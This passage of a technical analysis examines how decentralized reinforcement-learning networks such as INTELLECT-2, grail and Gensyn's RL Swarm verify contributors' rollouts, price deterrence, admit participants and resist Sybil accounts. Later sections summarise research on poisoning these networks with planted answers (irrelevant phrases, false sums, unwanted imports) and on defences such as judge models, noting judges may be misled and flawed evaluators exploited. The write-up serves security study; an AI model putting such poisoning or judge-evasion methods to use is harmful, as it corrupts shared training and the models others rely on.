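
Workers had to deposit 200 tokens to join. Prime Intellect had sent them these tokens during onboarding, according to its setup guide *Deploy Worker on Your Own GPUs*, whose sample log shows a machine starting the INTELLECT-2 software. The guide warns that the company may slash contributions for faked hardware or fake data. Prime Intellect's *Contribution Guidelines* describe contributed computing as "purely a donation" for testing, and list slashed rewards as a penalty for suspicious activity and a possible ban for serious violations.

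A slashed worker could lose credit for its contributions, its place in the pool, and tokens from its deposit, all of which it had received for free. None of these documents gives the size of a slash.

With $L$ close to zero in money, random audits deter cheating only if $g$ is close to zero too. It may well have been, because a volunteer who wants to save electricity can switch the machine off more easily than cheat. Some participants may have wanted a higher place in the contribution rankings or hoped that the tokens would be worth something later, and their gain was real but hard to value in money. INTELLECT-2 is therefore a poor test of whether slashing deters people with money at stake. Prime Intellect has since stopped work on that version of the network software. Its repository page, *Prime Protocol Development Setup*, shows that the code was archived on 27 January 2026.

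### How many files the validators rejected

Prime Intellect published no count of rejected files or evicted workers for INTELLECT-2. The technical report, launch post and release post describe the checking procedure but not its results, so readers cannot tell how many bad files the validators stopped, if any, or how often they evicted an honest worker.

It also seems that few outsiders could have tried to cheat. Jaghouar and colleagues thank 18 compute contributors by name, two of whom appear to be co-authors, though the list may be incomplete.

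The closest published figure comes from SYNTHETIC-2, the later data-generation run, in which Prime Intellect counted 37 slashes among a total of four million samples. At that rate, INTELLECT-2's batches of 4,096 rollouts would produce about one slash every 26 steps. But SYNTHETIC-2 used a newer version of TOPLOC, and Prime Intellect did not report what share of the samples validators examined. If they examined a tenth, the rate per examined sample was ten times higher.

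Templar Research's account of grail-v0 gives no totals for bans or rejected rollouts either, although the project streamed its training metrics publicly.

### Grail trained while validators were still checking

Each of grail's six-minute windows lasted 30 blockchain blocks. In window 10, for example, miners generated rollouts with the weights the trainer had published at the end of window 9. In window 11, the trainer learned from those rollouts while validators checked a sample of them and miners produced the next batch. If validators caught a miner in window 11, the trainer could exclude it from window 12 onwards. By then, however, the trainer had published weights trained partly on that miner's rollouts, and every other miner was using them.

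Templar Research chose this arrangement so that the trainer never had to wait for the validators. To limit the risk, the trainer used rollouts only from trusted miners. Trust depended on a miner's output and reliability in earlier windows, so a saboteur would first have had to do honest work. A ban lasted about two hours, or 20 windows.

Templar Research says a dishonest trusted miner can affect only one window of training, which assumes that validators examine the miner in the next window and that their checks detect the fault. But validators sampled miners as well as rollouts, and the post does not give the sampling rate. If they examined a quarter of the miners in each window, a cheating miner would have contributed to four windows on average before its ban. The limit also did not apply to faults that the checks missed, so miners could tamper with their opening tokens indefinitely until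 Templar Research added the percentile test.

The effect of a bad window can also outlast the ban. Templar Research describes no procedure for returning to earlier weights, so a bad update stays in the model unless later training happens to correct it. Training on honest rollouts might soon restore a lowered success rate, but it would do less to remove a planted habit that still earns full reward, because the grading doesn't penalize it.

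To see how much difference checking before training makes, suppose a worker cheats on every batch and validators check each batch with probability $p$.

| Audit probability | Bad batches used when checking comes first | Bad batches used when training comes first |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 |
| 25% | 3 | 4 |
| 10% | 9 | 10 |

These are averages up to the moment a validator catches the worker. Checking batches before using them always keeps out one more bad batch, the one in which the validator finds the fault. That prevents all the damage if validators examine every batch, but if they examine only one in ten, the audit rate affects the damage far more than the order does.

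A single batch can still contain many rollouts. Templar Research calculated its training curves from about 440 prompts per window with 16 answers each, or roughly 7,000 rollouts. The top miner alone delivered more than that in a window. If the curves cover the data the trainer used, one trusted miner could in principle have supplied all the training data for a window.

### Whether a two-hour ban deters

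Grail's miners earned Bittensor's token, so a ban cost them income. But the scoring rule also made shortcuts very profitable. If miner $i$ delivers $c_i$ valid rollouts in a window, its weight in the payout is

$$w_i \propto \left(\frac{c_i}{\sum_j c_j}\right)^{4}$$

A small miner that doubles its output therefore earns about 16 times as much. If it does so by cheating, it gains the equivalent of 15 windows of honest income each time it gets away with it. If validators catch it, it loses 21 windows of honest income, assuming that the rejected window pays nothing and the ban covers the next 20. Cheating fails to pay when

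$$p > \frac{15}{15 + 21} \approx 42\%$$

If grail had paid in proportion to output, cheating would have gained a miner one window of income, and a detection rate of 4.5% would have been enough to deter it. Templar Research chose the fourth power to encourage faster code and to stop miners from splitting their work among several identities. Under this rule, validators have to catch cheaters about nine times as often for the ban to deter them. Lengthening the ban to 24 hours, or 240 windows, would lower the required rate to about 6%.

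A ban also does little to deter a miner that plans to leave soon, since it takes away only future income. That income can shrink for reasons unrelated to the miner's conduct. When grail's developer left Bittensor in April 2026, the network's token fell by about 15%, according to Own Your Mind's *Templar's Exit*. A deposit that the project already holds can deter even a miner that plans to leave.

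### The evidence from grail's training run

Templar Research reports that the one-window exposure did not destabilize learning in its experiments, and partly credits safeguards in the trainer, such as limiting how far an update could shift the probability of an answer and discarding groups with equal rewards. These measures keep single updates from growing too large, but they do not check whether a miner planted something in an answer.

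Over its 100 windows, the main run made roughly 320 updates to the model. The share of problems the model solved in one attempt rose from about 3% to 41%, and the share it solved at least once in five attempts rose from 10% to 63%. Results on 500 problems held back from training improved at nearly the same pace, so the model had not simply memorized its training set.

The trained model also improved on other tests. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 57.9% with four worked examples in the prompt to 72.2% with none. On AMC 2023, a mathematics competition, it rose from 7.5% to 25%. Grail kept pace with the centralized comparison run even though its trainer used rollouts up to eight updates old.

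These results are good evidence that training on delayed rollouts works for a small model. They are much weaker evidence that a bad window does no harm, because Templar Research does not say whether any trusted miner cheated during the run. If none did, the smooth curves show only how training goes without such cheating. Five internal runs with the same settings reached almost the same final performance, which makes a lucky result less likely but does not settle whether a bad window does harm.

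A 1.5-billion-parameter model may also be less prone to instability than a large one. In Prime Intellect's tests, Jaghouar and colleagues found that smaller models remained stable while both of their 32-billion-parameter models became increasingly unstable during training. Templar Research also trained a 7-billion-parameter model, but on Bittensor's test network, where miners had less to gain by cheating.

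Sabotage could succeed even in a stable run, since accuracy can keep rising under attacks like those of Blagoev and colleagues. A more direct test would be to have a trusted miner submit known bad rollouts for one window, and then compare the model's accuracy and answers with those from an undisturbed run. Templar Research reports no such test.

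## Deciding who may contribute

Banning a machine has little effect if its owner can return at once with a new account. How hard it is to return depends on who can register and whether anyone can turn newcomers away.

### What "permissionless" can mean

A project can admit machines in several ways:

- With open registration, anyone who completes a fixed procedure can take part.
- With invitations, the project sends each newcomer permission to join. A program can do this automatically.
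- With a whitelist, only identities on a list can contribute, and the project decides who goes on it.
- With fully trusted hardware, the project runs every machine itself or hires it from a supplier it knows.

In the strict sense, a network is permissionless if nobody can refuse a participant who meets the published technical requirements. In a looser sense, it is permissionless if no person has to approve each newcomer. In the launch post for INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues wrote that anyone could "permissionlessly contribute". The run may have met the looser definition, but it did not meet the strict one, because each machine needed an invitation from a server that Prime Intellect controlled.

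### Joining INTELLECT-2

The technical report by Jaghouar and colleagues and Prime Intellect's setup guide together give this sequence:

1. The owner installs the worker software, which checks the GPUs, memory, storage, network connection and supporting programs.
2. The owner approves the deposit of 200 tokens, and the software registers the owner as a provider on the ledger, a blockchain that records who contributes.
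3. Once the provider is on a whitelist, the software registers the machine and uploads its IP address and hardware details to a discovery service, a directory of new machines.
4. A validator approves the machine.
5. The orchestrator, the server that hands out tasks, finds the machine in the directory and sends it a signed invitation.
6. The ledger confirms the invitation, and the machine joins the pool.

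The hardware checks ran on the owner's machine, so an owner who altered the software could have reported GPUs that did not exist. Prime Intellect's guidelines prohibited unauthorized changes to the software, but enforcing that rule required a way to detect them. The setup guide does not explain what the validator examined in step 4.

Honest owners could fail the checks for technical reasons. The software needed direct access to Docker, a program that runs other programs in isolated containers, which ruled out many rented cloud machines. The speed requirement seems to have been lenient. In the guide's sample log, a machine with four A100 GPUs got in with a download speed of 165 megabits per second. At that speed, the 62 GB policy file would take 50 minutes to download, compared with INTELLECT-2's average of 14 minutes.

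The signature on the invitation covered the machine's address, the pool, and the pool's broader category of work, so nobody could copy the invitation and use it for a different address or pool. Jaghouar and colleagues describe the invitation as protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a server with requests. Workers did not need to know the orchestrator's address in advance, so the project did not have to publish it. Also to guard against these attacks, only the orchestrator could see the workers' IP addresses in the directory.

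The project could refuse a machine by not sending it an invitation, although invitations were not meant for vetting. A machine that never received one would keep waiting. The relay servers' firewall enforced the decision by blocking machines outside the pool, and the servers limited how many requests each IP address could make.

### The whitelist in the worker's log

Neither the launch post nor the technical report mentions a whitelist. The evidence for one comes from the setup guide's sample log, which shows the message "Provider is not whitelisted yet" four times, about ten seconds apart. Registration succeeds on the fifth attempt, and the machine later starts the INTELLECT-2 software.

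Prime Intellect told participants to expect a few such attempts before their status updated, but did not publish its approval criteria. An approval in under a minute suggests that a program granted it or that someone had already cleared the account. The log may also be atypical, since the server's name suggests a development system. The log shows that the worker software checked a whitelist, but not that Prime Intellect used the list to keep anyone out.

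The technical report's abstract describes a swarm of "permissionless compute contributors". Prime Intellect's release post repeats most of that sentence but omits "permissionless". The omission could be an editorial choice, and it is weak evidence of how admission worked.

In June 2025, Prime Intellect advertised SYNTHETIC-2, its data-generation run, with "no waitlist, no permission required" and no limit on how much computing power a participant could contribute. The company may have been comparing the run with its earlier, more restricted ones, so this does not prove that INTELLECT-2 had a waiting list. For INTELLECT-1, a pretraining run, Prime Intellect's *Rent & Contribute Compute* required participants to rent a machine with eight H100 GPUs. People who wanted to use their own hardware could only sign up for news.

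SYNTHETIC-2 accepted both rented and privately owned machines. According to Prime Intellect's guide for renters, verifying a rented machine could take 10 to 15 minutes. Owners of small GPUs could wait longer. Prime Intellect's *Grouping for Smaller GPUs in SYNTHETIC-2* explains that a GPU that could not hold a whole model had to wait until enough similar machines had joined to form a group. These technical delays are compatible with open admission, as is a whitelist if a program adds everyone who asks.

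### Roles that stayed closed

INTELLECT-2 let strangers generate rollouts and nothing else. Prime Intellect kept the other roles on machines that it trusted.

| Role | Task | Reason given for keeping it closed |
|---|---|---|
| Trainer | Compute new weights | None |
| Validators | Accept or reject files | None |
| Orchestrator and discovery service | Find and invite machines, hand out tasks | Simpler coordination |
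| Relay servers | Pass the weights on to workers | Avoid the complexity and security risks of direct exchange between workers |

The run sent weights to workers through relay servers. Workers could instead have passed pieces of the weights to one another, provided each could verify the pieces it received. Jaghouar and colleagues decided against this because workers would have seen one another's IP addresses and could have attacked one another. They considered the protection needed against such attacks too complex for the run.

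A central orchestrator and discovery service have drawbacks. Coordination stops if either fails, and everyone has to trust whoever runs them, which the developers acknowledge may not suit a permissionless network. They planned to replace both with a distributed hash table, a directory spread over many machines.

The project probably kept the trainer and validator roles closed because it had no way to check them. TOPLOC can show which model processed a text, but not whether a trainer computed an update correctly. A dishonest trainer could publish any weights, and a dishonest validator could approve an accomplice's files or have an honest worker evicted. Opening the validator role would have required several validators to check the same file, plus a rule for settling disagreements.

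Workers also had to trust the project. They could use a checksum to detect a damaged download, but not to check how the trainer had produced the weights.

Grail-v0 also had a central trainer, but Templar Research gave a different reason for it. Templar considered rollout generation the bottleneck, so it distributed that work and kept the trainer simple and fast.

### Psyche and Agora

Nous Research announced that Psyche's test network would use a whitelist and promised a permissionless network later. It asked interested hardware owners to get in touch by email. The announcement gives only one screening criterion, a general requirement that hardware deliver its work in a reasonable time.

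An earlier test of the same code, in 2024, trained a 15-billion-parameter model on machines from established suppliers such as Oracle, Lambda Labs and Crusoe. A project using such suppliers knows whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Even so, Nous Research intended the test network to check the integrity of the work that screened providers sent in.

Agora, a network that trains an eight-billion-parameter model without reinforcement learning, admits contributors through their accounts on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. According to Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow*, the account is used only to identify the contributor. If the network is full, it rejects newcomers outright.

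A newcomer that gets a place downloads a copy of its part of the model and then spends 400 training steps, typically several hours, receiving averaged weights from other machines. It then processes data for another 100 steps before its own weights count towards the average and can influence those of the other machines.

Pluralis introduced the delay so that new machines could catch up without disturbing the rest. It also slows a saboteur's return after a ban, because a new account would have to take part for hours before its weights counted. Someone with enough machines could still prepare many accounts in advance, as long as there were free places.

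### What admission adds to a proof

Registration ties each file to an address, so when a validator rejects a file, the project can exclude that address and take its deposit. But the address does not identify the person who controls it. Most of the 18 contributors whom Jaghouar and colleagues thank appear under online handles, and the documents on joining describe no identity check. A provider that has signed a contract or passed a screening has more to lose than one known only by a handle.

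Admission also determines how much a penalty is worth. Suppose an evicted owner can return at a total cost of $c$, including the new deposit, any fee, and the income missed while waiting. Then eviction can cost the owner no more than $c$, so $c$ takes the place of the loss $L$ in the deterrence condition:

$$c > \frac{1-p}{p}\, g$$

As before, $p$ is the audit rate and $g$ is the gain from getting a bad file accepted. Eviction deters nobody if evicted contributors can get new identities immediately and for free.

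The number of identities matters more to a saboteur than their price. At a 10% audit rate, one identity gets nine bad files through on average, so a hundred identities would get 900 through. At 160 rollouts per file, that is 144,000 rollouts, enough for 35 INTELLECT-2 batches. If the project admitted only one new identity a day, the same attack would take more than three months, and INTELLECT-2 ran for only two weeks.

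Closed pools also protect the validators' computing time. Random text takes almost no computation to produce, but if it has the right format, a validator may have to run a prefill to reject it. In an open pool where anyone can easily create new identities, an attacker could keep the validators busy with such files. INTELLECT-2 could limit this by evicting a worker after its first rejected file, provided that the owner could not rejoin immediately.

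Screening workers before they join cannot stop them from cheating later. A machine can pass every hardware check and then switch to a smaller model. A respected data centre can load the wrong weights by mistake, or an intruder can take over its machines. Screening may make these problems less common, but the project still has to check the rollouts to detect them. A network with strong enough checks on every rollout could admit strangers, but Gensyn's RL Swarm left entry open without such checks.

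### Grail's scoring rule and Sybil identities

Sybil identities are many accounts that one party secretly runs. Instead of checking who grail's miners were, Templar Research relied on the fourth-power scoring rule to make such accounts unprofitable. If a miner with $c$ rollouts divides them equally between two accounts, their combined score before normalization is

$$2\left(\frac{c}{2}\right)^4 = \frac{c^4}{8}$$

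The miner keeps one eighth of its original score. With $n$ equal accounts, it keeps $1/n^3$, so ten accounts would leave it with a thousandth.

Templar Research argued that scoring in proportion to output would encourage miners to split their work between accounts. Splitting wouldn't change their total earnings under proportional scoring, but if one account were banned, the other would keep earning. With the fourth-power rule, most miners would lose much of their income by splitting.

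The size of this effect depends on the competition, because grail computed the scores and then divided a fixed total among all miners. The table's figures are for the case where a single rival produces all the remaining rollouts under one account.

| Miner's share of rollouts | Share of payments with one account | Share of payments with two equal accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.015% | 0.002% |
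| 50% | 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 99.98% | 99.88% |

A small miner that splits its work between two accounts loses close to seven eighths of its income, but a dominant miner loses almost nothing. If validators then banned one of the dominant miner's accounts, the other would still receive 99.8% of the payments, whereas with a single account the miner would earn nothing during the ban. The rule is therefore weakest against the miner that supplies most of the training data, although it's unclear whether any miner on grail was ever that dominant.

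The same rule rewards miners for combining. Two honest miners of equal size can raise their joint score eightfold by working under one account. Newcomers earn very little compared with large operators, so a few large operators can receive almost all the money even when anyone may join. The top miner delivered about 55 times as many rollouts as a single A100 running the standard software, which gave it roughly nine million times the score.

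A saboteur who does not care about income can still split an account and accept the lost earnings. But grail also used the scores to decide which miners could supply data to its trainer. Each half of a split account has only a sixteenth of the original score, so a saboteur who splits could lose the ability to contribute data. If both halves still qualified, validators would have to catch each account separately.

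### INTELLECT-3 on a single cluster

Prime Intellect intended to use outside machines for reinforcement learning again. In its June 2025 post on SYNTHETIC-2, it said the run's tasks would be the basis for its "next distributed RL run" and named INTELLECT-3 as the model it was working towards.

Prime Intellect used no outside workers to train INTELLECT-3, which appeared in November 2025. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active for any one token. Prime Intellect trained it over two months on a cluster of 512 H200 GPUs. The reinforcement learning stage used 60 machines with eight GPUs each, 16 for training and 44 for generating rollouts.

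Neither the technical report nor the release post, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-3* (2025), explains why the company chose a single cluster. Senghaas and colleagues stress that training needs very fast connections between machines. That explains the choice for the 16 training machines but not for the other 44, which do not need to exchange data with one another. Senghaas and colleagues also note that their software can run inference on several clusters, so it did not require a single one.

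The size of INTELLECT-3 may have played a part. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take about 212 GB. Sending them at INTELLECT-2's average broadcast speed would have taken 48 minutes, while a training step of INTELLECT-3 took about 25. Workers could have continued with older weights in the meantime, as they did in INTELLECT-2, but the lag would have grown. Few private owners could have run a model this size without splitting it across machines.

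INTELLECT-3 also replaced the weights while answers were still in progress. The inference machines paused briefly, loaded the new version and continued the same answers. Without this, a step took more than twice as long. If strangers had run these machines, a validator would have needed to know where in each answer the weights changed and to keep a copy of every version used, which could be up to eight for a single answer.

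The tasks had also become harder to check. In the software engineering tasks, the model could take up to 200 turns to edit a program and run commands, and a test suite then graded the result. The company kept more than 20,000 prepared environments for these tasks. A validator would have had to recreate the right environment and rerun the tests to verify a reward reported by a stranger. Other tasks involved web searches, whose results can change from day to day.

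These reasons are all plausible, but Prime Intellect has not confirmed any of them. Outsiders still contributed indirectly to INTELLECT-3, because its programming tasks drew heavily on the SYNTHETIC-2 dataset. Prime Intellect also invites outsiders to contribute tasks and grading programs through its Environments Hub. Trusting these contributions is a different problem, since the company can read a grading program before using it. Prime Intellect itself had published the main environments used for INTELLECT-3.

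Later accounts suggest that training took place in known data centres. Nebius' *Prime Intellect*, an undated page by a cloud supplier, describes the company generating rollouts on "every onboarded cluster" and collecting them for central training. This spreads the work over several sites but relies on suppliers that Prime Intellect has taken on, not anonymous volunteers. Prime Intellect's 2026 home page, *Own Your Intelligence*, reports about 11 hours of GRPO training on 128 GB200 GPUs, a data-centre model, and offers customers dedicated clusters. Prime Intellect's blog posts from 18 May to 5 June 2026 cover research, partnerships and hosted services, and none of their titles announces another run open to strangers' machines.

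## Sharing rollouts without proofs in Gensyn's RL Swarm

In RL Swarm, every node trains its own model. A node can learn from answers that other nodes share, but no trainer combines the results into one policy. An inference proof such as TOPLOC shows whether a required model processed a text, but RL Swarm required no particular model. During setup, a node's owner could enter the name of a model of their choice. Amico and colleagues note that, in principle, a participant could even be a person writing answers for the swarm.

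In RL Swarm, a bad rollout directly affects only the nodes that pick it, whereas in INTELLECT-2, a harmful rollout that passed the checks changed the one model that every worker then downloaded. A node's owner who distrusts the other nodes can also train alone. But a node that has learned something harmful may repeat it in the answers it shares.

### One round of SAPO

The nodes learned with SAPO, short for Swarm sAmpling Policy Optimization. Amico and colleagues use "rollout" for all of a node's answers to one question, which the rest of this section calls a group. One round goes as follows:

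1. The node draws questions from its own dataset. Each has a known answer that a program can check.
2. It generates several answers to each question.
3. It broadcasts some or all of its groups. With each one it sends the question, the correct answer, and information on how to check the answers.
4. It builds a training set from a number of its own groups and a number of groups from other nodes.
5. It grades the answers with its own reward program.
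6. It updates its own model with GRPO or a similar method.

Each owner decides how to choose outside groups in step 4. In the controlled experiments, nodes first discarded groups whose answers had all earned the same reward (zero advantage), then picked at random from the rest. A node needs the rewards to apply this filter, so it must do some of the grading before choosing.

Nodes share plain text because their models may split words into different tokens. The receiving node converts the text into its own tokens and computes their probabilities as if its model had written them, even when that is unlikely. Planted text therefore gets full weight in training, as in INTELLECT-2.

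The number of other nodes that train on a group depends on how many groups each node shares and how many it takes. If every node shares four groups and takes four, each group ends up in one other node's training set on average, compared with three if every node shares two and takes six.

### What local grading catches

Nodes do not rely on each other's rewards, so a dishonest sender has no reward to falsify, and INTELLECT-2's range checks on reported rewards would serve no purpose here. If a node shares only nonsense, every answer in the group earns zero, so the group provides no training signal.

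However, the sender supplies the correct answer. Suppose a node shares the question "What is 17 × 6?" and lists the correct answer as 112, when it is actually 102, along with four answers of 112 and four of 102. A receiver that trusts the sender gives the wrong answers an advantage of +1 and the right ones −1. The receiver could easily redo this multiplication, but Amico and colleagues don't describe such a step. Their experiments used problems generated on demand, so a receiver would not have had a fixed list of solutions to compare with.

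Local grading also misses anything in an answer that doesn't affect the result, and the SAPO experiments suggest that such things may spread quickly. Amico and colleagues first rewarded correct formatting separately, then dropped that reward because the right format spread through the swarm almost immediately without it. The format did help an answer score, since the grading program had to find the result in the text. But nodes could pick up any other habit in the same way if it often appeared in well-rewarded answers.

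### The controlled experiment

Amico and colleagues trained eight copies of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters for 2,000 rounds. The tasks came from ReasoningGYM, a program that generates puzzles and checks the solutions, and covered nine types, including arithmetic, logic and calendar problems. Each node trained on eight groups of eight answers per round, and only the split between its own groups and those from other nodes varied.

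| Own groups and outside groups | Total reward over all nodes and rounds | Gain over training alone |
|---|---|---|
| 8 and 0 | 561.79 | – |
| 6 and 2 | 854.43 | 52.1% |
| 4 and 4 | 1,093.31 | 94.6% |
| 2 and 6 | 945.87 | 68.4% |

The even mix did best, and its gain is the 94% that Gensyn advertises. Each node also generated fewer answers, 32 per round instead of 64.

Some of the gain probably came from the filter rather than from learning from other nodes' solutions. Nodes that trained alone had to use all eight of their groups, even the useless ones. If a model solves 5% of its attempts, about 66% of its groups of eight contain no right answer, so it learns from fewer than three groups per round. With the even mix, a node would have one or two useful groups of its own plus four outside groups chosen only from useful ones, which is about twice as many useful groups even if the other nodes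 are no better at the tasks. A fairer baseline would have let isolated nodes keep generating until they had eight useful groups, as INTELLECT-2's workers did to fill a batch.

When each node trained on two of its own groups and six from other nodes, rewards swung strongly as nodes learned and then forgot. Amico and colleagues suggest two causes. Weaker models' answers may have harmed better models, and the nodes took many groups from the pool while adding few. Simple arithmetic supports the second cause. For any given node, the other seven add 14 groups to the pool per round. At a solve rate of 5%, fewer than five of those groups would be useful on average, but each node is set to use six.

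All eight nodes were honest and started with the same model, so relying heavily on other nodes' rollouts can do harm even without an attacker. The exact ranking of the mixes is less certain because the published curves show the spread among the eight nodes, not among repeated runs.

### The open demonstration

Thousands of people then ran nodes on their own hardware, with various models. Gensyn operated a judge to measure progress. After each round, a node requested an evaluation, received a random ReasoningGYM question, and sent back one answer for the judge to score. The judge did not check the rollouts that nodes shared with one another.

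After about 175 rounds, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models trained in the swarm had significantly better cumulative performance than the same model trained in isolation. Swarm training made little difference for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3, a stronger model. Amico and colleagues suspect this was because the demonstration sampled without filtering, which let in many useless groups.

These results are harder to interpret than those of the controlled experiment. Nodes joined and left, and their owners chose the hardware and could choose the model. The evaluation procedure did not check that an answer came from the model the node was training, so an owner could have used a stronger model to answer the judge, though there is no sign that anyone did.

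The demonstration also provides little evidence about security, since nobody deliberately shared harmful rollouts to test their effect. Amico and colleagues propose better filtering as future work for large swarms in which "trust cannot be assumed".

### CodeZero's frozen evaluator

On 12 November 2025, programming tasks called CodeZero replaced ReasoningGYM in the swarm, according to Gensyn's *How It Works*. The change made the local reward less reliable. Gensyn's *Legacy Environments* explains that the ReasoningGYM tasks had exact checks, but CodeZero used a language model to estimate whether a program was correct.

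CodeZero had three roles. Participants ran solvers, which wrote programs, learned from them with GRPO and shared them with other solvers. Proposers were models that wrote new problems and tests, adjusting the difficulty across five levels based on how often the solvers succeeded. Solvers could also draw problems from two public collections, MBPP and CodeContests. The evaluator, a model whose weights did not change during training, assigned the rewards.

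According to Gensyn's launch post, *CodeZero*, the evaluator used a local model to read each program and estimate whether it would pass its tests, without running it. The reward combined this estimate with simpler checks, such as whether the code was valid and fitted the problem statement. Because no node ran a stranger's code, a malicious program could not attack the machine that graded it. INTELLECT-2's developers accepted that risk and ran programs in a sandbox.

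The evaluator was a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters according to Gensyn's *RL Swarm* repository or 4 billion according to Gensyn's *CodeZero* documentation page. Neither source reports how often the evaluator's estimates were right.

When problems are hard, even a fairly good evaluator can reward more wrong programs than correct ones. Suppose, using invented rates, that a solver writes a correct program 10% of the time, and the evaluator approves 90% of correct programs and 20% of wrong ones. Out of 100 programs, the evaluator approves 9 correct ones and 18 wrong ones, so two thirds of the rewarded programs do not work.

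If the errors are random, the solver can still learn. A correct program earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2, so training favours correct programs, but more slowly. Systematic errors do more harm. If the evaluator regularly approves wrong programs written in a certain style, training reinforces that style. Solvers then share programs written that way, and other nodes using the same evaluator approve them too. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural graders because models can exploit such errors. In CodeZero, false successes could also lead proposers to set harder problems, on which a larger share of approved programs would be wrong.

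A working program can also contain unwanted content. Even if an evaluator correctly predicts that the program will pass its tests, the solver may learn to write the same content. The check against the problem statement might catch some of this, but Gensyn doesn't describe a check specifically for it.

### Attacks through shared answers

Blagoev and colleagues measured what one dishonest participant could do in a network of this kind. Two of the three researchers worked at Gensyn. The team trained three honest models and one malicious model together, so a quarter of the shared answers came from the attacker. The mathematics experiments used Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, and the programming experiments used a coding model of the same size. Each update drew on 32 prompts with 12 answers each. The researchers repeated every experiment five times and averaged the results over 100 updates.

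Each attack used only shared text and aimed to give the honest models one unwanted habit.

| Habit the attacker tried to teach | Task | Effect on the honest models |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a fixed, irrelevant phrase | Mathematics | Almost 100% success within 40 updates |
| Writing needlessly long answers | Mathematics | Answers more than twice as long |
| Getting one simple sum wrong | Mathematics | About 90% success |
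| Importing an outside software library | Programming | Over 50% success |

The false sum also reduced accuracy on new questions that required that addition. Training rewards were a less consistent sign of an attack. They fell significantly in the programming attack but only slightly when the models learned the irrelevant phrase.

Blagoev and colleagues call a network horizontal when every node contributes some answers to each prompt, and vertical when each node chooses its own prompts and produces the whole group of answers to each. When the malicious share was very low, horizontal attacks failed, but the vertical attack they tested lost little of its effect. RL Swarm is vertical because SAPO's nodes share whole groups. This matters because few attackers could supply a quarter of the answers in a swarm of thousands.

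The attacks also worked on larger models, with 3 billion parameters, though most took longer to succeed. Blagoev and colleagues explain that planted answers stand out less once honest answers also earn high rewards, so the attacker has to plant more. Hiding the correct solutions from the nodes did not stop either of the two attacks the researchers tested it on.

They did not attack RL Swarm itself, but concluded that existing systems without defences are susceptible. One important difference is that their honest nodes trained on every shared answer, while a SAPO node trains on a sample. If a quarter of the nodes are malicious and a node takes half of its groups from outside, about an eighth of its training data is malicious.

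SAPO's filter, which drops groups whose answers are all right or all wrong, could remove that advantage. At a solve rate of 5%, only about a third of honest groups pass the filter, but an attacker can make sure that all of its groups pass. The attacker's share of the remaining pool then rises from a quarter to about half, and its share of the node's training data rises to about a quarter, the same as in the study. The open demonstration did not use this filter.

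Ordinary centralized training with GRPO doesn't give attackers this opportunity. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) calls GRPO essentially robust to poisoned preference data because the model writes its own answers and a rule grades them. The paper excludes the attacks of Blagoev and colleagues because it assumes a trusted compute provider.

### Defences against planted content

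Blagoev and colleagues tried several defenses, but none stopped every attack. One was a KL penalty, which penalizes changes from the model's original behavior. It barely slowed the attack at either of the two strengths they tested, and it interfered with normal learning. They also decided against discarding answers with unusual rewards, because that would remove the rare successes too.

A check on token probabilities worked better. The honest models chose each token from the 50 most likely ones, so a receiving node could run a shared answer through its own model and reject it if any token fell outside the top 50. This stopped the irrelevant phrase and the library import, but not the false sum, probably because the wrong digit was among the 50 most likely tokens. It also could not stop the long answers, because the attacker had generated them with the trained model itself.

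This check works only if every node runs the same model. In RL Swarm, an unlikely token may come from a different model, and a node can't keep a copy of every other participant's weights.

For mixed networks, the researchers had a separate language model judge each answer. An answer earned nothing if the judge found anything false or irrelevant in it, even when the final result was right. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the judge, this stopped the phrase and the import completely. The honest models learned the false sum for about 50 updates and then unlearned it. Long answers still got through, and the researchers recommend a length limit suited to the task.

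They also measured how often different judges accepted planted and honest answers.

| Judge | False sums accepted | Irrelevant phrases accepted | Honest solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion parameters, verdict only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 7 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
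| 32 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

The judge that caught the phrase most often also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. A rejected solution earns zero reward, so GRPO treats it as a wrong answer and trains the model away from it. The largest judge accepted nearly all honest solutions but often missed the phrase. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore irrelevant additions.

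Few RL Swarm participants could have run the best of these judges. At two bytes per parameter, its weights take up 28 GB, and Gensyn required at least 32 GB of memory on machines without a supported GPU. CodeZero's evaluator was much smaller, and it estimated whether a program worked rather than looking for planted content.

Using the trained model as its own judge would avoid the extra memory, but this failed because the models ended up accepting everything. Training rewarded them for high-scoring answers without identifying which answers were malicious, so accepting every high-scoring answer was the best strategy.

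The attackers in these experiments did not try to get around the defences. Blagoev and colleagues warn that text written to mislead a judge model might pass it, so a determined attacker would probably get more planted answers accepted than the attackers did here.

### Verde and reproducible kernels

Gensyn had already developed a way to check other people's computing. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, describe how a client with little computing power can settle a dispute between machines. The client gives the same job to at least two providers. If they return the same result, the client accepts it. If not, a referee, who can be the client, looks for the point where they diverged:

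1. The providers send hashes of the model's state at various points in the job. The referee finds the last point at which they agree and the first at which they differ.
2. The providers rerun that stretch and send hashes for shorter intervals, until the dispute is down to one training step.
3. They send hashes for each operation within the step, such as a single matrix multiplication.
4. The referee recomputes the first operation on which they disagree and rejects the provider that got it wrong.

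The referee needs about a hundredth of the resources required to run the whole model. The client gets the right result if at least one provider is honest, but if all of them return the same false result, there is no dispute and the client accepts it.

Verde works only if honest machines' results match to the last bit. To ensure this, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a set of kernels (the small programs that carry out a model's operations on a GPU) that add numbers in the same order on every type of hardware. On an A100 GPU, RepOps made a Llama model with one billion parameters about 60% slower. With two providers, the total GPU time is about 3.2 times that of running the model once normally. That is far less overhead than cryptographic proofs, which Arun and colleagues put at 10,000 times the original computation or more, but much more than the 1% that TOPLOC added for INTELLECT-2's workers.

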